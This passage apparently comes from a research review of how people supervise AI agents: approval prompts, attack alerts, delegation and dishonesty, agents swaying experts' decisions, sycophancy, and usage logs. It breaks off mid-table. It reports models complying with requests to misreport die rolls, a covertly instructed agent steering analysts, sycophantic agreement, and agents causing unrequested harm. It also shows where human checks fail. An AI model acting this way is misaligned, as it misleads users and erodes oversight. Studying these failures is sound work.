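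People noticed something odd 8% to 9% of the time, whether or not they began the study confident that they could spot problems with AI. Those who trusted the agent's answers less during a task noticed something 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those who trusted them more. But participants reported this trust after the task, and noticing something odd would itself have lowered it.

Li and colleagues also conclude that people recognise risky tasks without acting more safely, since participants rated manipulation of a medical report as very serious but rarely noticed it. The questionnaire undermines this conclusion, because in the version for one task, participants learned about the manipulation from the same question that asked them to rate its severity. Their ratings therefore do not show what they were aware of while working. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers,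 offers better evidence of a gap between recognising risk and acting safely, although it relies on what people say they do. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents had almost three times the odds of approving actions without close review. This estimate allows for how much developers used agents, but some may have known about an incident because they had caused it.

### Warnings that interrupt

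The interrupting alert worked best in tasks where people could easily check the output. It raised the rate at which people noticed the problem from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task. It helped much less with travel bookings (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%), where finding the problem meant comparing many details. The checking formula predicts this difference, because an alert can make someone stop and look but does not reduce the effort of checking or make the check more likely to succeed.

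The alert group had 60 people, and each did three of the nine tasks, so about 20 people did each task with the alert. A rate of 15% is therefore three people out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. The researchers also inferred which tasks were hard to check from the tasks themselves, and did not measure the time or effort checking took.

The alert appeared when the output was suspicious, and every task in this study contained an attack, so it never gave a false alarm. Outside the laboratory, software would first have to detect the attack, and it would sometimes be wrong. Frequent false alarms would teach people to dismiss the alert. Even with an alert that was always justified, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of tasks.

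Warnings could also reassure people. Among participants who noticed nothing, those with the stronger warnings often reported a larger increase in trust. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A user who reasons this way treats the existence of a warning system as proof that somebody else is watching. Similarly, Skitka's students followed more wrong instructions when they felt the aid had taken over responsibility.

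### Wanting to be asked

Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands when the software asked them, but all 20 students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues objected that the agent had emailed a professor without asking. The students' trust varied by task. Within one session of about 45 minutes, their average trust on a five-point scale was 3.10 for the email task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four. They trusted the agent most when it recommended an internship, which also involved judgement but left the decision with them. Lee and See would call this specificity, since the students attached their trust to a particular function rather than to the agent as a whole.

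Students raised similar objections to a harmless action. When the agent drew up a two-day schedule, it also saved a file to the student's folder, and eight of the 20 were surprised to find it there. The schedule was useful to them, but the agent had changed something on the computer without telling them.

It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority, because the task told students to have it draft *and send* an email. They missed having a last look at the text before it went out. The researchers inferred delegation regret from written comments, which two of them coded with close agreement, and did not ask students to rate it. All the students did the tasks in the same order and used a version of OpenClaw that sends email without a preview. The stakes were low here too, because the students knew the email was going to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger objections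 when a real professor receives the message.

A sample of 20 is enough to show that the objection is common. If 14% of similar students had no objection, a sample of 20 would have only a 5% chance of including none of them. But the study measured what students wanted, not whether they would have read the preview carefully. Fifteen asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, which are the kind of safeguard that Anthropic's testers mostly clicked through.

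### Finishing more and understanding less

Agents also produce long analyses that look finished and are hard to judge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent on a data-science task from the company's hiring process. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that did not record who had left. Participants were told in the instructions that this information was missing. They had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had been given several days.

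On its own, the agent tended to use circular reasoning. For example, it might count everyone with few meetings as having left, then use the number of meetings to predict who left. The resulting model would be right nearly every time because it only reproduces the agent's own rule, and nobody could learn from it who really leaves. Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it, including four with above-average expertise in data science.

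The researchers rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more of it tended to produce work that was less complete (a correlation of −0.59, on a scale from −1 to +1) but to understand it better (+0.73). Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero on understanding, because they could not explain how their models worked and had not realised that the data lacked a record of who left.

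According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results support this only weakly. Across only 17 pieces of work, validity averaged 52% when people had delegated the coding and 62% when they had steered it by hand. The researchers tested a similar gap, between people who understood their work well and people who did not, and it was not statistically significant. The evidence that delegators finished more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their work was less valid.

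The time limit may have created part of the trade-off. People who explored the data first often ran out of time, but they might have both finished and understood the work if they had been given several days. Participants also chose their own way of working, so the study cannot show that delegation caused the poor understanding. Someone who knew little about data science had more reason to delegate and would have understood less anyway.

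The eight experts as a group scored 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for the others, but three of the eight scored zero. All three had left most of the work to the agent, and one of them had started three additional agents and run out of time before looking at their output.

Without help from AI, participants also judged flawed work that they had not produced. Most noticed errors stated openly in the text, but almost nobody noticed errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Some apparent over-reliance on agents may therefore be a general weakness in checking finished work, which would also appear when people check a human colleague's analysis.

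### What people say about their own oversight

Participants who trusted AI more with delegated work before the session were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work more highly. Many also misjudged how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 less expert participants left more to the agent than they had said they usually would, and none left less, though some might have kept to their usual practice on a familiar task. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, reports that users can describe lapses in their oversight but may not recognise them as they happen.

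In *CoworkerBench* (2026), 54 people worked through office tasks in a simulated organisation, mostly with an AI assistant. The assistant did most or all of the work on 96 of 173 workdays, but only two people said they would trust an AI to do such a day unchecked. These results are consistent if the others checked the assistant's work, and 18 people did catch a mistake. But a survey that asked only about trust would have wrongly suggested that these people gave AI little of their work.

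### Delegating a lie

In the experiments so far, people wanted good work but often failed to check whether they got it. Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report ten rolls of a die, at one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

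Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed it in one of three ways: by writing a rule for each result, such as "if the die shows 1, report 1", by choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or by setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
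|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each result | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The shares were almost the same in a first study of 597 people, where the researchers decided who delegated, and in a second of 801, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that it is a lie, but turning a dial towards profit doesn't require spelling the lie out.

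The figure for the dial probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The result held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the size of the reported numbers, but careless choices would also have raised those numbers. This is less of a problem for the examples, where one option in three was honest.

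Köbis and colleagues separately tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually instruct AI agents. They asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human and a language model that would report die rolls for them. The writers themselves classed about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules and far below the result for the dial. People did not ask for detectably more cheating from the machine than from the human. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for humans.

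Whether a person or a model received the request made a larger difference. When the instructions called for complete cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. People complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions.

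People seem slightly more willing to delegate to an AI when they can hide it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people playing economic games delegated 42% of decisions to an AI when others could not tell, and 38% when they could. But people also use human delegates to avoid the discomfort of being selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people tended to choose the human agents who would give the least away. In that paper's own experiment, group members had to contribute to avoid a shared loss, and delegating to artificial agents made them more cooperative. The effect of delegation on behaviour therefore depends on the situation and on how people give their instructions. Many may not want to delegate at all, since 74% of participants in the language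 experiments of Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

### Approval as a check and as a choice

An approval step can give users a chance to catch errors and let them decide whether and when an action happens. Anthropic's testers show how badly approval can fail as a check for errors when prompts are frequent and almost all are harmless. The students with OpenClaw wanted control over what was sent, so they wanted to see the email first whether or not it contained a mistake. A designer could take account of both results by letting an agent carry out routine steps alone and having it stop only before the few actions that reach other people or cannot be undone. None of these studies tested whether users would read those rarer prompts more carefully.

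The best-supported finding across these studies is that people's statements about their trust, confidence or vigilance are a poor guide to how they supervise an agent. It appears in Li and colleagues' work, among the professionals in the data-science study, and in the survey of developers. These studies used different tasks and measures, so it does not depend on any one small sample.

The small samples are a bigger problem for detecting moderate differences. Twenty people are enough to show an objection that everyone shares, but too few to show whether delegation lowers the validity of work by ten percentage points. If validity scores vary from person to person by about 30 points, as the completeness scores did, detecting that difference reliably would take around 140 people in each group. The samples are also too small to settle how expertise matters. Technical experts noticed slightly less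 than others in one study and understood more in another, where four of the six experts who built a model still missed its central flaw.

These experiments also cannot distinguish between the evolutionary account and the account based on attention, learning and incentives, because none of them compared a human-like agent with an equally reliable plain one. Refusals dropped over a long session, as the second account predicts, and the prompts contained only a line of code, with no social cues. The die-roll results need a different explanation, because people who turned the dial towards profit were not mistaken about the machine's reliability. No one in these experiments risked their own files, accounts or reputation, as people do when they use agents in their daily work.

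## Experiments on expectation, persuasion and deference

Researchers could count mistakes in the approval experiments because each planted command was dangerous and each die roll had a true value. But much of the work people hand to agents has no single right answer. Two competent people may disagree about what to measure or which risk to accept. The outcome then depends on what the user expects the agent to be good at, and on whose view prevails when the evidence allows more than one.

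### How one task shapes expectations of the next

In 2024, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa and his colleagues argued that people generalise about a language model much as they would about a person. Someone who sees a student solve a hard equation will expect the student to be able to add up a bill, and may expect the same of a model that solves one. This usually works with people because human abilities tend to go together, but a model's abilities can be much more uneven.

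Biswas and colleagues tracked such expectations as people moved from one task to another. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant for spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did the three tasks in random order, with ten items in each. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

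People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task gave an estimate about three points higher at the start of the next, or about four points higher in a simpler analysis.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. The same assistant did every task, so a user who knew nothing about its grammar could sensibly take its success with pictures as weak evidence. In this experiment the evidence was misleading, because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately. Some people's tendency to rate everything highly does not fully explain the carry-over. When the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task predicted the next starting estimate, and the order of the tasks was random.

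Within each task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. The researchers compared each change of belief with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If a person's starting belief carries as much weight as *n* earlier observations, then after the *t*th answer it should change by

(result − current belief) / (*n* + *t*),

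where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it answer eight questions out of ten correctly. The AI then gets only three of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule, the user should now expect 55%, or 11 correct answers out of 20. Participants moved about half as far as the rule required, and at that rate the user would still expect about 67%. The researchers had estimated *n* by asking people how much a single right or wrong answer would change their minds, so participants moved more slowly than their own predictions implied.

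This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, but whether people use an AI also depends on how they rate themselves. In Biswas and colleagues' data, people delegated more when they rated the AI highly and less when they felt confident in their own ability. Someone could therefore stop using an AI after losing only a little faith in it.

Participants who scored higher on AI literacy began with slightly higher expectations than others. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes another study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

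Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every item, which users of agents rarely see. Someone who sells through an agent, for example, sees the price it got but not the price a better agent would have got. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bargained for both sides of a market, some running on Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger agents got clearly better prices, but people with the weaker agents rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and people with the stronger ones at 4.05. Of 28 people who used both, 17 preferred their run with the stronger model and 11 preferred the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

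### An agent whose opinions came from a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand their work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with a randomised trial of 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment.

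The analysts used Claude Code for about an hour to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all the cooperative's farms or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four decisions before reaching a recommendation.

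| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

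A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. That could push the estimate past the board's threshold.

A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and another determined which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin tosses. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its side, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

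The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had no influence. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, then 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin that decided the agent's choice landed differently. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent agreed by chance in half of those cases, which adds the remaining 14% of decisions.

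The researchers had registered four questions in advance of their analysis, and the answers to two of them were much less certain.

| Question | Effect of the agent's opinion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Did analysts choose its option on the four decisions? | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Did they abandon a position they had already taken? | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Did they make the recommendation it favoured? | +17 points | 0.069 |
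| Did they make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate? | +23 points | 0.110 |

The agent's opinion had an estimated effect of 17 points on the recommendation, with a plausible range from about −1 to +35 points, so it may have had no direct effect or a large one. The p-value was 0.069, meaning that if the opinion made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the researchers had less data on it than on the four earlier decisions.

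The agent could still influence the recommendation indirectly, because the four decisions had already produced an estimate. In an additional analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the coin tosses for those decisions to predict whether each recommendation was to extend or discontinue the service, and they were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

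Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against a position they had already taken. The effect was 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI gave no reliable protection, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. However, the trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

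The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People with firm views about how to assess farms might have resisted more. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration is a minor problem for an effect of 72 points but a greater reason for caution about the weaker results.

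The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so it does not show that analysts defer more to an agent than they would to a persuasive colleague. Cornelißen compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure to pull later estimates towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions, and a colleague who always spoke first might have had a similar effect.

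### What the analysts knew about the agent's influence

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and none of them guessed that somebody had assigned the agent its opinions.

The evidence that the agent planted ideas in people's minds without their knowledge is weaker than the figures suggest. Some commentators drew that conclusion, and 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind describing the result as classic subconscious manipulation. But the agent made its arguments openly in the chat, and the analysts later recalled most of their decisions accurately. Nearly half of the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own. People also usually explain a choice by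 giving their reasons without saying where they first heard them, as an analyst might defend a statistical method without mentioning the lecturer who taught it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they went along with it.

Either way, the board would not learn about the agent from these explanations. The analysts' confidence would not help either, because those who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) points out that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

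### When following the agent is not a mistake

Neither option was wrong here, so following the agent was not over-reliance. When two options are equally defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion saves time and loses no accuracy. Many of the analysts probably had no view when the agent gave its own. Even those who switched sides may have responded sensibly to a good argument.

Working with the agent may also have improved the analyses. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI (about three out of 50) and 55% of those done without it (about six out of 11). The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it. However, 新智元 says the 11 analysts chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and the comparison does not show that the agent prevented the flaws.

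Deference still matters here because the options reflected different priorities. Counting every farm equally gives a smallholder's results as much weight as a large producer's, while weighting by production gives the large producer's results more. The right choice depends on whom the cooperative wants to help, and an analyst might reasonably have asked the board. Cornelißen reports that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A reviewer who looked only for errors would not notice the missing explanations or the analysts' deference.

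Deference also weakens the evidence that agreement normally provides. Suppose five analysts face the same decision, and their profession is evenly divided on it. If they decide independently, all five will choose the same option about 6% of the time. If they all use agents that favour the same option, and each analyst has an 86% chance of following the agent, they will all agree about 47% of the time. Someone reading their reports could mistake the agents' preference for a consensus among experts. This can happen even without hidden instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

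Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents a related argument by the legal scholar Thomas Smith. He considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than a person's own judgement. Each decision to follow it may be rational, but he thinks many such decisions over a career may erode the abilities on which meaningful human control depends. Institutions add to the pressure to follow the advice if they demand reasons only from people who reject it. The coin-flip trial cannot test whether abilities erode, because an hour is too short for anyone to lose a skill. But it shows that advice can strongly influence people even when it is no better than the alternative.

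### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Sometimes a person should decline to choose. Across their five film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people the same six questions, such as what colour a turtle was in an Italian cartoon, with or without the unreliable AI advice. Participants could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

| Experiment | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
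|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, nothing at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, nothing at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, nothing at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically, as they do with AI summaries in search engines. This suggests that advice can influence people even when they aren't looking for it.

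As well as filling gaps in people's knowledge, the advice led them to give a wrong answer or none to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. With nothing at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with it, so this happened on at least 18% of the questions. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

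Participants asked for advice somewhat less often when money was at stake. In the third experiment, for example, they asked for it about 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. Where money did increase that willingness, the increase was similar with and without AI.

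A right answer earned $0.10 and a wrong one lost $0.10, so answering was worthwhile only if a person had a better than 50% chance of being right. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 but were right on only 17% of questions. Answering made sense given their confidence, but they were mistaken to believe the AI. They declined only 2% of questions and got about 81% wrong, so they lost about $0.38 each over the six questions. People without AI lost about $0.08 each, so they also guessed a little too readily.

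Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this deference cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Three stronger models the researchers also checked were often right about these films, though all three failed on the hardest question. People who had used such models may have had good reason to trust the advice. The experiments therefore show what happens when an AI that people are used to believing is wrong, but not how often that happens or whether mostly correct advice would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

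### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for a similar tendency to let an AI override one's own judgement. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Shaw and Nave did not let participants answer "I don't know", so they could count wrong answers but not how many people would have preferred not to answer.

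These results look very different from older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. One likely reason is that people in those experiments, like Logg's participants, had already made their own guess. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before they gave one, and many had no idea what colour the turtle was. In the coin-flip trial, the agent usually spoke first. Forming an opinion beforehand may therefore make people somewhat harder to sway, although analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

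The difference may also depend on how much people know about the problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on business strategy with a specialised agent system, with GPT-4o or without AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without producing better work. Experience may have helped managers test the advice against cases they remembered, which a degree does not necessarily do. In the coin-flip trial, experience did not reliably protect analysts, but none of the options was wrong, so experienced analysts had no errors to catch.

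### Flattery, warmth and signs of effort

The agent in the coin-flip trial often influenced people by disagreeing with them. AI systems can also influence people by agreeing with and praising them, a tendency usually called *sycophancy*. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and others and by Cheng and others in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider alternatives and more confident in their existing beliefs.

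Under the definitions used in the approval experiments, it is hard to say who defers to whom when a user talks to a sycophantic agent. The user's opinion prevails, but the user may count the agent's agreement as a second opinion. Someone who asks such an agent to review a plan before delegating it may become more certain of the plan even though nobody has examined it. An agent that argues for an opposing view can at least make the user aware of that view.

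*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on the "labour illusion", in which people rate a result more highly when they can see signs of a computer working on it, whatever its real quality. It also cites a study in which long displays of a model's reasoning made people perform worse and left them poor judges of how well they had done. Many agents show a running account of their steps, and users may take a long account as a sign of care even if they can't follow it.

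Warmth and expressed confidence are harder to separate from what a system says. The synthetic voice in Cohn's experiment made the same kind of information seem more accurate, which suggests that delivery matters. In the film experiments, by contrast, people's confidence may have risen simply because they had an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues offer three possible explanations: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make committing to it seem to have fewer downsides, or fluent wording may suppress the doubt that would normally make people pause. Experimenters could separate these by giving everyone the same wrong answers, worded confidently for some people and hesitantly for others. If people given the hesitant wording said "I don't know" more often, the tone would be at least partly responsible; if they didn't, the mere presence of an answer would be a better explanation.

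### Showing people what the agent decided

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose making decisions visible while the work is under way. An agent could present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Cornelißen adds that users can do some of this themselves by noting which way they lean before they write a prompt. The trial did not test these remedies.

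Before testing a related design, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the running account of its steps hard to follow. One person without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and some stayed absorbed in it longer than they had intended.

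The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat. It lists decisions the agent has made without being asked and suggests directions the user might explore. The user can also discuss the task in the panel without changing what the agent is doing. For example, if someone asks for a potluck sign-up page, the agent has to decide how to assign the dishes. Without Sidecar, the user might discover that decision only in the finished page.

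Sixteen people built a web application or made a video with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they spent less time switching away from the task and felt more involved in what the agent was doing. They considered alternatives they said they would not have thought of, and noticed decisions that their own instructions had left open. They also reported a higher mental workload. Some of it came from thinking about the task, which they welcomed, and some from interpreting the suggestions and relating them to the main conversation. Suggestions about steps far ahead were especially tiring.

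This is encouraging evidence that people can notice an agent's unrequested decisions when software points them out. It is weaker evidence that they would defer less, because people can feel involved in a decision and still accept the agent's option, as the analysts in the coin-flip trial did after discussing their decisions with the agent. Sidecar also combined the list of decisions with suggestions and a second chat, so the gains may not have come from the list. A stronger test would repeat the coin-flip trial with and without such a display and compare how often people chose the agent's option.

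If a panel lists every small choice, users may start to ignore it, as they can with permission prompts. A display could instead show which decisions affect the result. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under different choices. The cooperative's four decisions allow only 16 combinations, so an agent could calculate the estimate for all of them. The board could then see how many estimates exceed its threshold and which choices move the estimate across it.

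## Records of real use and users' own reports

People in these experiments worked with an agent for about an hour on tasks that researchers had chosen. In everyday use, people choose their own tasks, decide how closely to supervise, and change their habits over months. Companies that run agents record much of this behaviour, including whether a user approved an action or stopped the agent, but their records seldom show whether the user was right to do so.

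### Approving less and interrupting more

In February 2026, Anthropic reported how supervision of Claude Code varied with experience among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

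Anthropic concludes that people supervise the agent differently as they gain experience with it. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Results among the company's own staff suggest that the extra trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company are not typical users.

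The same figures could appear if experienced users had lost vigilance. Their interruptions may not make up for the actions they no longer check, because people interrupt for many reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

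New users can also intervene by refusing a prompt. A user who sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them will refuse at least one in about 9% of turns. If the recorded interruptions don't include these refusals, new users may stop the agent more often than experienced users do.

The two averages also do not show that the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. If automatically approved sessions made up 40% of the total and users interrupted only 5% of turns in them, a rate of about 12% in the other sessions would still produce an average of 9%.

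The most experienced users were also unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between signing up in September and the report's publication in February required starting about five a day. People for whom the agent worked badly probably gave up much earlier, and some of those who stayed may have preferred light supervision from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the software required manual approval by default, so some people may have taken time to change the setting.

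An experienced user who interrupts nine turns in 100 may have stopped every turn that was about to do damage, or none of them. To find out which, researchers would have to assess what the agent was doing in each turn, as well as count the interruptions.

### What users decide and what they leave to the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

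People who seemed to know more about their task left more work to the agent at a time. One instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Only 15% of novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice, which complicates the explanation that skilled users may delegate more because they can do so safely.

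People seem to supervise complex work less closely. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as tasks grow, so trust may not explain all of the decline.

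According to the August 2026 records, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites this contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely than prompts. They may well do so, because a plan is in ordinary language and appears before the work begins. But a plan also contains many steps, and a user may reject it over any one of them. Someone who objected to 3% of steps, whether in a plan or a prompt, would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. Users may also reject a good plan because they prefer another, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they found.

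The 3% refusal rate leaves out actions that users had exempted from prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a user who thinks they have exempted one familiar tool may have exempted nearly everything.

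A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This may be reasonable for someone working on a disposable copy of a project, but the records do not show how many users were doing that. Others may have been tired of prompts. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because "permission fatigue" was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Since 14 August, new sessions on the main individual and team plans have run in auto mode unless users chose otherwise, so later records will contain fewer human decisions about single actions.

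### Harm in flagged sessions

The August report also compares harm under manual approval and auto mode. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

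Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages do not show that auto mode prevented harm, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. In the invented example below, both modes are equally dangerous and the system catches every harmful session, but it flags more harmless ones in auto mode.

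| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
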